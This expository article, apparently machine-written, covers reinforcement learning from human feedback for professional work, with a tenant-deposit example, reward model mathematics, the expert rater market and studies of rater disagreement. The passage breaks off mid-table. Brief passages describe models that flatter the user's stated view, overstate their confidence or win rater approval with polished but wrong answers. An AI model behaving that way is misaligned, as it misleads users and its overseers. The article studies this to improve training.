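# Reinforcement learning from human feedback in law and other professions: documented failures and proposed remedies

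## How human feedback trains a model, and why professional work is a hard case

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model to produce answers that people, or a model of their judgments, score highly. Developers apply it after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns language and facts by predicting the next word of ordinary text. Raters are the people whose judgments developers use for training or testing. Nearly anyone can rate a dinner recipe, but a question of law, medicine or finance requires an expert rater, meaning someone qualified in the field. Even an expert may have trouble seeing that an answer is wrong.

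Researchers have documented several problems with this training. Qualified raters disagree about the same answer and find wrong answers convincing. Models give answers that match the user's stated view, express more confidence than their accuracy supports, or produce text that looks like a legal memo without the underlying legal work. It is often easier to show that a model behaves this way than to show whether the training caused it, and at which step.

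### One question through the training

In a hypothetical case, a tenant moved out 40 days ago, and her landlord has neither returned the deposit nor explained why. She asks a chatbot whether she can get it back. Her state's statute sets a 30-day limit, after which the landlord loses the right to make deductions. Until last year, the limit was 45 days.

The model in training, called the policy, produces two answers. Answer A tells her in three sentences that the deadline passed ten days ago, that she can demand the full deposit, and that she should check that she gave the landlord a forwarding address. Answer B is a page long, with headings, a case citation and a draft letter, but it applies the old limit and so tells her to wait another five days.

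A rater reads both answers and marks one as better. The two answers and the mark make up a preference pair. The rater often uses a scale, either five points from "A much better" to "B much better" or eight points so that no tie is possible. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers then usually reduce the mark to a plain choice. Lambert adds that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative, which matters a good deal in law. If the policy had applied the old limit in both answers, the rater could still have picked the clearer one, and the pair would still have gone into the training data.

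The policy will produce far more answers during training than any team could read. So the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to stand in for the raters. It takes a question and an answer and returns one number, $r$. The usual link between these scores and the raters' choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical tool for ranking things from paired comparisons:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

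If the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the formula puts the chance that a rater picks A at about 69%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the data as probable as possible, which means minimising $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ summed over all the pairs. Only the gap matters, so adding 5 to both scores changes nothing. An answer's accuracy affects training only as far as raters noticed it. If qualified raters split evenly over two answers, the best-fitting gap is zero, the same as for two answers that everyone found equally good.

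The last step trains the policy to earn a high score without drifting too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ an answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The first term is the expected reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's, computed as the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this movement is penalized. Developers penalize it because the reward model was trained only on the kinds of answer that raters compared, and its high score for a very different answer may be an error.

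The objective has an exact solution, in which the odds of A against B equal the starting odds multiplied by $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. Suppose the starting model gives B twice as often as A, and $\beta$ is 0.4. If the reward model scores A 0.8 higher than B, the multiplier is $e^2$, about 7.4, and the trained policy gives A nearly four times as often as B. With the same starting model and $\beta$, if the raters had instead preferred B for its headings and citation, and the reward model had scored B 0.8 higher, the trained policy would give B about fifteen times as often as A.

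Two common variants change parts of this procedure. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model, by replacing $r$ in the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) still uses scores, but it samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each score with the group's average. If eight answers to the tenant average 0.5, training makes an answer that scores 1.2 more likely and one that scores 0.4 less likely. Instead of preference pairs, the scores can come from an automatic check or from marking each answer against written criteria, which is where much of the paid expert work has gone.

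### Who the expert raters are

Early chatbots relied on thousands of workers at firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI, who wrote example replies and scored the chatbots' own. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the trade, developers had begun to worry about a plateau by 2025, as chatbots trained on these scores had become good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much real work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can check whether code runs. No such test exists for a financial analysis, so to create one, developers have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what good work must contain.

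The product is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for marking an answer to a given question. A rubric for the tenant's question might award five points for applying the 30-day limit and two for mentioning the forwarding address, and deduct five for citing a case that does not support the point. *This doctor is training AI to do her job*, a CNN report by Gold, describes experts who write such rubrics after consulting others in their field and then use them to grade the model's responses. Comparing pairs is still in use, and Lambert still describes contracts for preference data as a working part of the industry.

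Much of the recruitment goes through intermediaries. The best documented is Mercor, which began as a hiring platform and now supplies specialists to AI developers. Its standing advertisement for lawyers, *Legal Expert (J.D./LL.B.)*, requires a law degree, a current licence and experience of practice. An AI system interviews applicants for about 20 minutes. Mercor then verifies their licences and places them in a pool until it has a project for them, which can take a week or several months.

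The advertised tasks are close to ordinary legal work. Lawyers draft a motion or brief from a set of facts, along with a reference answer, which is an answer accepted as correct and used to judge others. They grade contracts and discovery work that a model has drafted, and check whether each citation supports the proposition it is cited for. They also flag answers that state the law correctly but would still lose, given the court, the standard of review or the facts. To catch such an answer, a rater has to know more than a list of correct legal propositions. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* reports from Sweden that experts write legal questions and clinical cases hard enough to make the model fail, and then correct the result.

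Reported pay varies by field and source. Mercor quotes $100 to $150 an hour for its law projects. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters have advertised up to $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. Mercor's website put its average across all fields at $86 an hour in January, according to Fortune (2026), and at $111 later in the year, according to Dagens PS. Dagens PS also reports Mercor's estimate that the average AI trainer across the industry earns $31 an hour. All of these figures are advertised rates or company averages, and trainers with a high hourly rate may still get few hours of work.

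Less is public about how long tasks take than about what they pay, though time may matter more for quality. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project that paid at least 300 people, including biologists with doctorates, $100 an hour to answer specialist questions. Each question took about two hours, so one answer cost about $200, before any second opinion. One worker in the 凤凰网 report spent several hours on each task, writing a question, an ideal answer and the criteria that made it ideal; she never learned whose model she was training. By contrast, a freelancer in bianet's *Humans in the machine* said that the client had sharply cut the time allowed for each task and that workers who ran over went unpaid. Such terms give a rater a financial reason not to look up a statute, even one they suspect has changed.

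Experts hired to rate answers may also not do the rating themselves. In a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, Mercor's spokeswoman said that contractors must install time-tracking software, partly to stop them from using AI to critique AI, and that the company had caught some doing so. The report also follows an attorney with her own practice who takes on this work in slow months. This is probably common, since the work starts and stops at short notice.

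It is uncertain how far experts have replaced ordinary raters. CBS News' *AI is being taught how to do your job* reports that Mercor has more than 100,000 freelancers, and an analyst at the research firm PitchBook told Gold that the whole market is worth at least $17 billion. But Antonio Casilli, a professor at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, doubts that well-paid specialists do more than a small part of the work, according to Báo Mới's *Doanh nghiệp AI chi tiền mua chất xám của bác sĩ*, a Vietnamese account of Bloomberg's reporting. The same article reports that experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. Prolific does not disclose what share of the tasks they do, so this figure does not refute Casilli. A model described as "trained with lawyers" could therefore have received only a tiny fraction of its judgments from lawyers.

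Buying preference data also adds time pressure. Lambert describes a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, under which data arrives in weekly batches for six weeks and the developer expects to discard much of the earliest data. The answers have to come from the current family of models, because data on another model's answers trains less well, so the developer cannot easily wait for a slower and more careful team. Specialists in high demand must also be booked weeks ahead.

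### What makes professional work hard to rate

RLHF rests on the idea that telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Lambert calls this one of the core intuitions for why preference data works. It seems right for a poem or a recipe, but it is doubtful in the tenant's case. To see that answer A is better than answer B, the rater must find the statute, notice the amendment and work out which version governs this tenancy, which is most of the work of answering the question herself.

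Throughout the law, the right answer depends on place and date. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a case that closely matches the wording of a query but has been overruled by a later decision in the same jurisdiction. The meaning of a statutory term may also depend on how an agency interpreted it years ago. None of this is visible in the answer itself, so a rater licensed in one state can read a confident paragraph about another state's law and find nothing wrong with it. Preference data also becomes outdated. A pair of answers that a careful lawyer labeled correctly last year may now reward the one with the wrong legal limit, and the label doesn't show that this has happened.

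To check a citation, a rater has to confirm that the case exists, read enough of it to see whether it supports the point, and make sure it is still good law. If that takes fifteen minutes, checking a brief with twenty citations takes five hours and costs $500 to $750 at the rates Mercor advertises to lawyers, all to rate one answer. Raters and their employers will be tempted to check only a few citations, or to trust the ones that look familiar.

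Mistakes in legal work also surface late. A defective indemnity clause does no visible harm until someone relies on it, which may be in ten years or never. A client who received needlessly cautious advice will probably not find out. Koenecke and colleagues compare law with healthcare, since in both fields uncertainty makes a service hard to evaluate even afterwards, and the layperson who receives it cannot judge it. The comparison is imperfect because a biopsy or a later scan sometimes shows a doctor that she was wrong. A financial forecast can also be checked on a known date, though luck affects the result. Legal advice that nobody litigates gets no such test, so raters and developers have little evidence for correcting the original rating.

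For this reason, Koenecke and colleagues rank checking outputs as the hardest and most important of three technical problems, ahead of obtaining legal texts and labelling them. Users can generally tell when documents are missing, but a fluent wrong answer is harder to notice, like a logic error in software that still runs and returns a plausible result. They add that a busy lawyer who uses AI to save time may not spend that time checking its output. Busy raters may also not take the time to check the answers they rate.

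Finally, some legal questions have no settled answer. Competent lawyers who have read everything can disagree about whether a landlord acted in good faith, or which mode of reasoning a court used. How far experts agree varies a great deal with the task. Koenecke and colleagues conclude that only experts can produce the labels, several of them must label each example, and someone must reconcile the differences. They also suggest that the legal concept itself may need work where experts cannot even agree on what would count as a correct label, but a preference pair cannot record that conclusion.

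Expert judgments are expensive, but they seem to contain information that instructions leave out. Koenecke and colleagues report earlier work in which GPT-4 and Llama-2 struggled to identify modes of reasoning in US Supreme Court opinions, even with instructions equivalent to the human labellers'. A much smaller model, trained on legal text and then on the experts' labels, came close to human performance. GPT-4 and Llama-2 are now several generations old, so the gap may have narrowed or closed. The result is still relevant to the shift towards rubrics, which assumes that professionals can write down most of what they know.

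### Where a failure can show

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) is an early general list of problems with RLHF, grouped by whether they arise in the feedback, the reward model or the policy. It calls some of these problems fundamental, meaning that fully solving them would require a method other than RLHF. Professional work makes two of the fundamental problems acute: people evaluate difficult tasks poorly, and a misleading answer can win their approval.

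Separating these stages also helps in interpreting the evidence, because a study can show a failure at one stage without testing the next. It helps to distinguish four levels, illustrated here with the example of the tenant's deposit.

1. Raters' judgments. Researchers show answers A and B to lawyers, and many of them mark B. Training data from these lawyers would contain the error, but nobody has yet trained a model on it.
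2. The reward model. It scores polished answers with the old limit above plain answers with the new one. Training against those scores would push a policy the wrong way. How far it would move depends on $\beta$, and on how often the starting model produces such answers in the first place.
3. A policy before and after training. Researchers put the same questions to the model at both points, and the trained version applies the old limit more often.
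4. A deployed model only. Somebody asks a commercial chatbot and gets the 45-day answer. The cause could be RLHF, but it could equally be old web pages in the pretraining text, a search tool that returned an outdated guide, or instructions that the company added.

Only the third level links a change in behaviour to training. Even at that level, comparing a model before and after training shows that the training caused the change, but not which part of the training did. A stronger design trains two copies of the same starting model on different feedback, such as hurried ratings for one and ratings from lawyers who looked up the statute for the other, and compares the results.

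The levels rank evidence about causes, not the severity of harm. The tenant who waits five days for nothing is harmed just as much whatever produced the advice, and a failure in a deployed model may be the most urgent to fix even if it is the least informative about RLHF. Outsiders often can't get third-level evidence because they need the model from both before and after the training. To trace a change back to the raters, they also need the feedback. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it.

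## Disagreement among qualified raters

Housing lawyers who rate the same answers to the tenant sometimes give them different marks. Developers usually average the marks or take the majority view. Whether that helps depends on why the lawyers disagree.

One of the raters may have skimmed answer B and missed that it applies the old limit. Different raters make careless slips like this on different answers, so the errors mostly cancel out when enough people rate each answer. The slips also show up when a rater marks the same answer again some weeks later and gives it a different mark.

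If one lawyer scores every answer a point lower than her colleague, they never give the same score but still rank the answers in the same order, so their disagreement is less serious than it looks. Asking raters to compare pairs of answers eliminates this constant difference in strictness. If raters give scores instead, the developer can subtract each rater's average from that rater's scores.

Lawyers can also disagree because they differ in professional approach. One believes that a chatbot should tell a tenant the rule and refer them to a lawyer, while another wants it to draft a letter because he thinks the tenant will never see a lawyer. Each would rate the answers the same way next month, so collecting more ratings from them would only confirm that they disagree.

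Qualified raters also disagree when their field has not settled a question. Suppose a landlord gave a reason for keeping the deposit in a text message, and the state's courts have split on whether a text message counts as written notice. Careful lawyers will disagree even if they take the same approach. This kind of disagreement is concentrated on particular questions, regardless of who rates them.

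A single agreement figure combines different sources of disagreement. To separate them, researchers need several raters for each answer, repeat ratings by the same person, and some explanation from the raters of what they were looking for, but most studies have only the first.

### How researchers measure agreement

Raw agreement is the share of answers to which two raters give the same mark. Its weakness is that raters agree partly by chance: two lawyers who toss a coin over every answer will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

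$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater kept her overall proportions of "correct" and "incorrect" but assigned the marks at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance agreement has a large effect when most answers get the same mark. If two lawyers agree on 90 of 100 answers, the correction lowers their agreement score more when nearly all the answers are good than when the set is mixed.

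| | Mixed answers | Mostly good answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark "correct" | 45 | 90 |
| Both mark "incorrect" | 45 | 0 |
| They differ | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

With the good answers, each lawyer marks 95 as correct, so chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, and kappa falls just below zero. Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox. Gwet's AC1 avoids it by using an estimate of chance agreement that shrinks when one mark dominates. Xu, Lindholm and colleagues (2026) chose AC1 in *LP-Eval* because, they argue, kappa can make reliable raters look unreliable.

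But the low kappa also reflects a real disagreement. Each lawyer found five bad answers, and they had none in common. The 0.89 is a fair summary for someone who wants to know whether most of the answers are good, but these lawyers gave no consistent information to a developer who wants a reward model to recognise the bad ones.

Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians mark answers from five language models. Pairs of physicians agreed 89.1% of the time on answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small model, and 82.9% of the time on answers from the larger Gemma 3 27B. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was lower for the small model (0.618) than for the large one (0.656). About 86% of the small model's answers were wrong, and physicians who mark nearly everything "incorrect" will often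 agree by chance.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and works even when some marks are missing. It is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed within each answer and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the raters' marks were shuffled. Alpha can also weight a three-point gap more heavily than a one-point gap. By a common guideline, an alpha of 0.67 is acceptable and 0.80 is good.

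Majority agreement, which requires only that at least two of three raters choose the same label, is a much weaker measure. Three people who pick at random among three labels will produce a majority 78% of the time, and with two labels they always will. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports majority agreement of 96.0% and an alpha of 0.615 for three annotators with legal training who labelled 500 queries, and presents both figures as support for its AI judge.

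For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). It divides the variation in the scores into three parts and asks how much comes from the answers:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

The term $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$ measures how much raters differ in strictness, so this version of the ICC counts those differences as disagreement. If one lawyer scores four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2, and another scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1, raw agreement is zero and the ICC is 0.77, although both lawyers would prefer the same answer in every pair.

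The ICC has its own form of the prevalence problem, because it falls when the answers being rated are similar in quality, even if the raters are just as careful. Suppose raters are equally strict and the residual variance is 0.5. The ICC is 0.75 for a varied set of answers, whose true quality has a variance of 1.5, but only 0.29 for a set of similar answers, whose variance is 0.2. This matters more as models improve, because their answers to an ordinary question increasingly resemble one another.

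### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) is a psychiatry study that includes both scores and interviews. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users with symptoms ranging from attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) to suicidal thoughts, at three levels of severity and three of directness. They collected 360 answers, 90 each from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2.

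Three certified psychiatrists held a 90-minute calibration session in which they went through the scales, rated practice examples and discussed where they differed. Each then rated all 360 answers alone, without knowing which model had produced them, on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). One factor, "Boundaries", covers how clearly an answer states the limits of a chatbot and advises the user to seek professional help.

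| Factor | ICC, one rater | Alpha | Mean, rater A | Mean, rater B | Mean, rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
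| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

By the usual guideline, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and every factor falls well below that. The ICC is 0.204 even for correctness, where a shared medical literature might be expected to help raters agree.

Jafari and colleagues also measured how far the psychiatrists' three scores for an answer lay, on average, from their mean. The spread was widest for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations (0.602 points) or supporting suicidal ideation (0.598), and narrowest for answers about ADHD (0.461). The paper's abstract says disagreement was highest for suicide and self-harm, but by this measure it was slightly higher for hallucinations. The psychiatrists disagreed a good deal in every category, and the gap between suicide and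 ADHD was modest, at 0.137 points (confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256).

In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists each described judging the answers differently. Rater A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone, and did not penalise a safe answer for being bland. Rater B considered a safe answer a failure if it was so cold that the user would close the chat, since that person might not try again. Rater C stressed how little a chatbot knows about the user's culture and circumstances. Rater C gave a high mark on boundaries only when the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while rater A thought it enough for the answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy.

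Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled, that neither more calibration nor a larger panel would resolve it, and that averaging the scores erases real differences in clinical philosophy.

### Approach, strictness or the wording of the scale

Much of this argument depends on the boundaries factor. On this factor, rater C gave a "2" to 332 of the 360 answers (92%), including 163 of the 170 to which rater A gave a "4".

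Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But a constant difference in strictness can also produce a negative alpha. If three raters always gave scores of 4, 3 and 2 respectively, alpha would be close to −0.5. The ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' scores rose and fell together weakly. Most of the disagreement on this factor therefore looks like a difference in strictness, though the interviews show that rater C had a reason for scoring low.

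The wording of the scale may also have contributed to the disagreement. Level 2 on boundaries begins with "No disclaimer" and then describes an answer that oversteps into diagnosis or treatment. Level 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and a recommendation of professional care where warranted. Many sensible answers probably fit neither level, because they recommend seeing a doctor without mentioning that the chatbot is an AI. Rater C's mark fits the wording about disclaimers, and rater A's fits the wording about referral. Separate yes-or-no questions about disclaimers and referral might have led them to agree on the facts. They would still have disagreed about how much a disclaimer matters, a much narrower disagreement than an ICC of 0.087 suggests.

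On the severity scale that Jafari and colleagues print, a 5 means "No foreseeable harm". Rater C's high marks therefore mean that C considered the answers safer than the other two raters did, and also less empathetic. That combination is possible, but Jafari and colleagues read the marks the opposite way, as a sign that C saw more potential harm than the others as part of a single coherent outlook. Since C was not simply a harsh marker, subtracting one overall average per rater would not bring the scores into line.

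With only three raters, the study cannot show whether a psychiatrist's ratings reflect a school of psychiatry or personal habits. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so the study also cannot distinguish careless ratings from firmly held views. The psychiatrists explained their ratings afterward, when people may make their reasoning sound more orderly than it was. Most of the answers were fairly good, with means around 4 on many factors, which lowers the ICC for the reason given above.

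Jafari and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits and call their result an existence proof. It is convincing as one, because three qualified people with a detailed scale and joint practice still produced scores that a developer could not safely treat as one standard. Nobody trained a model on the scores, so the result is evidence only about raters' judgments. Psychiatry may be an unusually hard field. The paper cites trials of the standard American diagnostic manual in which clinicians who examined actual patients reached kappas between 0.20 and 0.78, depending on the diagnosis.

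### What averaging can fix

Across all eight factors together, the psychiatrists' ICC was 0.269. About 27% of the variation in the scores came from differences between the answers, and the rest came from the raters and from noise. One psychiatrist's score is therefore a poor guide to what another would give. The average of several is better, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates by how much. If one rater has reliability $\rho$, the average of $k$ raters has reliability

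$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

For three raters this gives $3 \times 0.269 / (1 + 2 \times 0.269) = 0.525$, the figure Jafari and colleagues report. To reach 0.75, which the guideline calls excellent, the formula requires

$$k = \frac{0.75\,(1 - 0.269)}{0.269\,(1 - 0.75)} \approx 8.2$$

or nine raters in practice. For boundaries alone, with an ICC of 0.087, it requires 32. If a lawyer needed half an hour per answer and charged $100 an hour, nine ratings would cost $450. That is expensive, but a developer could afford it for a test set of a few hundred answers.

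If the additional raters resemble the first three, a larger panel can help by producing a stable score that a second panel of the same size would nearly match. But it cannot make the experts agree, and the average may describe nobody's opinion. When rater A gives 4 for boundaries and rater C gives 2, the mean is 3. On the printed scale, a 3 describes an answer with a partial disclaimer that is still mildly over-directive, a judgment neither psychiatrist made.

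A reward model learns only from gaps between scores, so the effect of this disagreement on training depends on how it changes the order of the answers. A rater who gives nearly everything a 2 hardly affects the order, so the other two raters would mostly decide it on boundaries. Disagreement becomes a problem when experts rank answers differently. If one lawyer scores three answers 5, 4 and 1, and another scores them 1, 4 and 5, the averages are 3, 4 and 3, and the second answer comes first although neither lawyer preferred it.

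Averaging two lawyers' ratings can favor a compromise answer, which is sometimes a good result because both lawyers find it acceptable. But if they disagree about which of two time limits applies to a tenant, an answer vague enough to fit both could get the best average while being the least useful to her. For this reason, some researchers have proposed training methods that keep the experts' views separate.

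### Studies with higher agreement

Other panels have agreed much better, though most had an easier task. The ten German physicians marked each answer as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. They had no calibration session and did not discuss the answers. On the 200 questions that all ten rated, raw agreement averaged 84.1%, kappa 0.612 and alpha 0.598.

The questions came from flashcards for a German medical examination, each with one blank to fill, and the physicians could see the reference answer on the screen. Abstentions did not count towards agreement. Even under these favourable conditions, the panel disagreed on some answers. Philipp and colleagues then had two physicians judge the answers to each of a further 3,600 questions, and 2,770 of the 18,000 answers (about 15%) lacked a majority. A tenth physician's vote settled 2,537 of these and left 233 unresolved.

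Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, a set of 1,331 preference pairs on Chinese legal tasks for testing reward models. A fixed rule or an AI judge scored candidate answers against rubrics, and the team kept pairs in which the higher-scoring answer led by at least 10% and ranked in the top half. Five master's students in law then checked the pairs, and the team discarded those where the student disagreed with the automatic score.

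A double-blind check on 5% of the pairs found 79.2% agreement between people, or 83.9% with ties excluded. With chance agreement at 50% for a choice between two answers, 83.9% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.68, not far from the German physicians. But the team had already removed close pairs, the ones most likely to divide lawyers. The check was also small, since 5% of 1,331 is about 67 pairs. The sample must have been drawn in some other way, though, because the reported 96.15% agreement on writing would require at least 26 pairs, and 5% of the writing pairs is only six.

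Agreement was highest on writing tasks, at 96.15%, and lowest on analysis tasks, at 64.71%. This is surprising, because drafting a pleading allows far more variety than identifying the disputed issues in a case. The gap is probably because the students could read the AI judge's reasons for its scores on the writing tasks but not on the analysis tasks. Two people who read the same argument before deciding will tend to agree, whether or not the argument is sound. The analysis figure may therefore be closer to how often law students would agree on their own.

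LP-Eval reports the highest agreement, an AC1 of 0.96 (0.94 elsewhere in the same paper). A final-year law student and a research assistant with a doctorate in law rated 100 legal propositions that language models had derived from decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union. Nearly all the ratings were high. Fidelity to the source averaged 2.95 out of 3, so giving every proposition a 3 without reading it would have matched the experts about 95% of the time. Two of the three language models that Xu and colleagues tried as AI judges gave every proposition the top mark.

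Only five propositions failed the basic requirements, all on the component that requires the text to state a legal norm rather than a fact. This component was also a significant source of disagreement between the raters. The AC1 supports the claim that the propositions were mostly good, but it is weak evidence that the raters would agree on which ones were bad.

*From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tested how well a model extracts legal issues from judgments, shows the same pattern. Two annotators gave the same score for the generality of an issue in only 18 of 28 cases (64.3%). AC2, an agreement statistic that gives partial credit for near misses, was at least 0.93 on every dimension.

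### Where lawyers part ways

*From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) studied disagreement among lawyers who read the facts of cases before the European Court of Human Rights and marked the passages that supported an outcome, known as rationales. The study then looked for features of a case that went with low agreement. It took a split vote among the judges, or the court's listing of a case as a key case, as a sign that the law was unsettled. It attributed disagreement to differences between the two experts when they had predicted different outcomes or only one of them already knew the case.

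These signs are imperfect. Two experts may predict different outcomes because the law is open, and the "personal" sign then reflects an unsettled question. The approach is still useful for training data because it needs no extra ratings. If the judges who heard a case split four to three, a developer has good reason not to treat one lawyer's preference about it as the correct answer.

Some disagreement among lawyers comes from the instructions. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), whose title refers to disagreement with machines, four legal experts independently labelled three human rights decisions, then met to compare their labels. They found little guidance in the literature on how to judge a rationale, so they had to agree among themselves on when a passage "supports" a conclusion. Discussion can therefore do more than produce conformity, since it can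 resolve disagreements in which lawyers use a word in different senses rather than hold rival philosophies.

### Unspoken criteria and changing minds

If experts could state exactly how they judge, a developer could record each approach and choose between them. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such statements help a small language model reproduce each expert's scores. Nine experts from language technology and IT scored business proposals on six dimensions, and later described their backgrounds, their criteria and their reasoning on some examples.

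Adding an expert's stated criteria to the background information made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts. For one, accuracy fell from 31.67% to 18.33%. Lin and colleagues suggest that much expert judgment is tacit, meaning experts use it without being able to put it into words. They also note that the experts wrote down their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may be partly a rationalisation.

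The result may equally reflect the method. The model had only eight billion parameters, and the technique used to add the criteria was developed for changing individual facts in a model. A larger model given the criteria in its prompt might have used them better.

Lin and colleagues also asked experts to score some proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by a point and 37.5% rose by a point. They do not state how many scores this covers, and the percentages are consistent with as few as eight. Because rises and falls were both common, the changes may reflect ordinary inconsistency rather than a real change of standards. Either way, they limit how much agreement to expect between raters. If a lawyer often changes her own score by a point, a one-point gap between two lawyers need not mean that they disagree.

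### Questions that yield stable judgments

The German study offers the cleanest comparison, because the same ten physicians rated the same 200 items in two ways. Their alpha was 0.598 on whether an answer was correct and 0.208 on whether the question was easy, medium or hard. The scales differ, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the physicians themselves are unlikely to be the cause of such a large gap.

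Lawyers show a similar divide. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) had two legal experts rate answers as a whole, then again after software split each answer into separate points. Agreement on correctness improved by 11%, while agreement on relevance improved little and stayed low. A lawyer can check whether a single sentence states the law correctly, but its relevance depends on what she thinks the client needs.

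Lin and colleagues make a similar distinction between dimensions that an expert can judge from the proposal itself and those that require outside knowledge or values. Their evidence for this distinction is weaker than it looks. Market size came out as one of the easy dimensions, though they earlier list it among those that often need outside knowledge. The model matched the experts on innovativeness only 4.1% of the time, which is worse than guessing on any short scale and suggests a fault in the model rather than in the experts.

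Raters agree most when they have something to check an answer against. For *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the researchers marked answers to questions about statutes and reached a kappa of 0.88. Both had the official answer and the relevant legal texts, which the paper says made reliable marking possible even without specialised legal expertise. In the tenant example, a developer can therefore expect raters to agree on whether the limit is 30 days, whether a cited case exists and whether the answer mentions the forwarding address. Lawyers will differ on whether the advice is too cautious or the letter should sound friendlier.

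However, raters who agree in this way can still be wrong if the reference answer is wrong. Two raters who both check against last year's statute will agree that the tenant should wait another five days, even if the current statute no longer requires it.

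## Training on disagreement instead of averaging it

Jafari and colleagues call averaged expert labels "arithmetic compromises" and recommend that developers train on the disagreement instead. Ordinary preference learning also averages, though less visibly. A preference pair usually does not record who the rater was, which state's law she had in mind, or whether she was judging accuracy or tone. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that influenced the rater's choice but is not given to the reward model as input.

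### How preference learning counts votes

Suppose ten lawyers compare three answers to the tenant's question. The plain answer tells her to demand the full deposit. The second adds a warning that cashing a smaller cheque from the landlord marked "payment in full" may settle the whole claim. The third only refers her to a lawyer. Seven of the lawyers find the warning slightly distracting. The other three have seen clients lose money this way, and would rather give no advice than leave the warning out. The table shows how much each group values each answer, out of 10.

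| | Seven lawyers | Three lawyers | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 8 | 0 | 5.6 | 0.70 |
| Answer with warning | 7 | 9 | 7.6 | 0.65 |
| Referral only | 2 | 5 | 2.9 | 0.15 |

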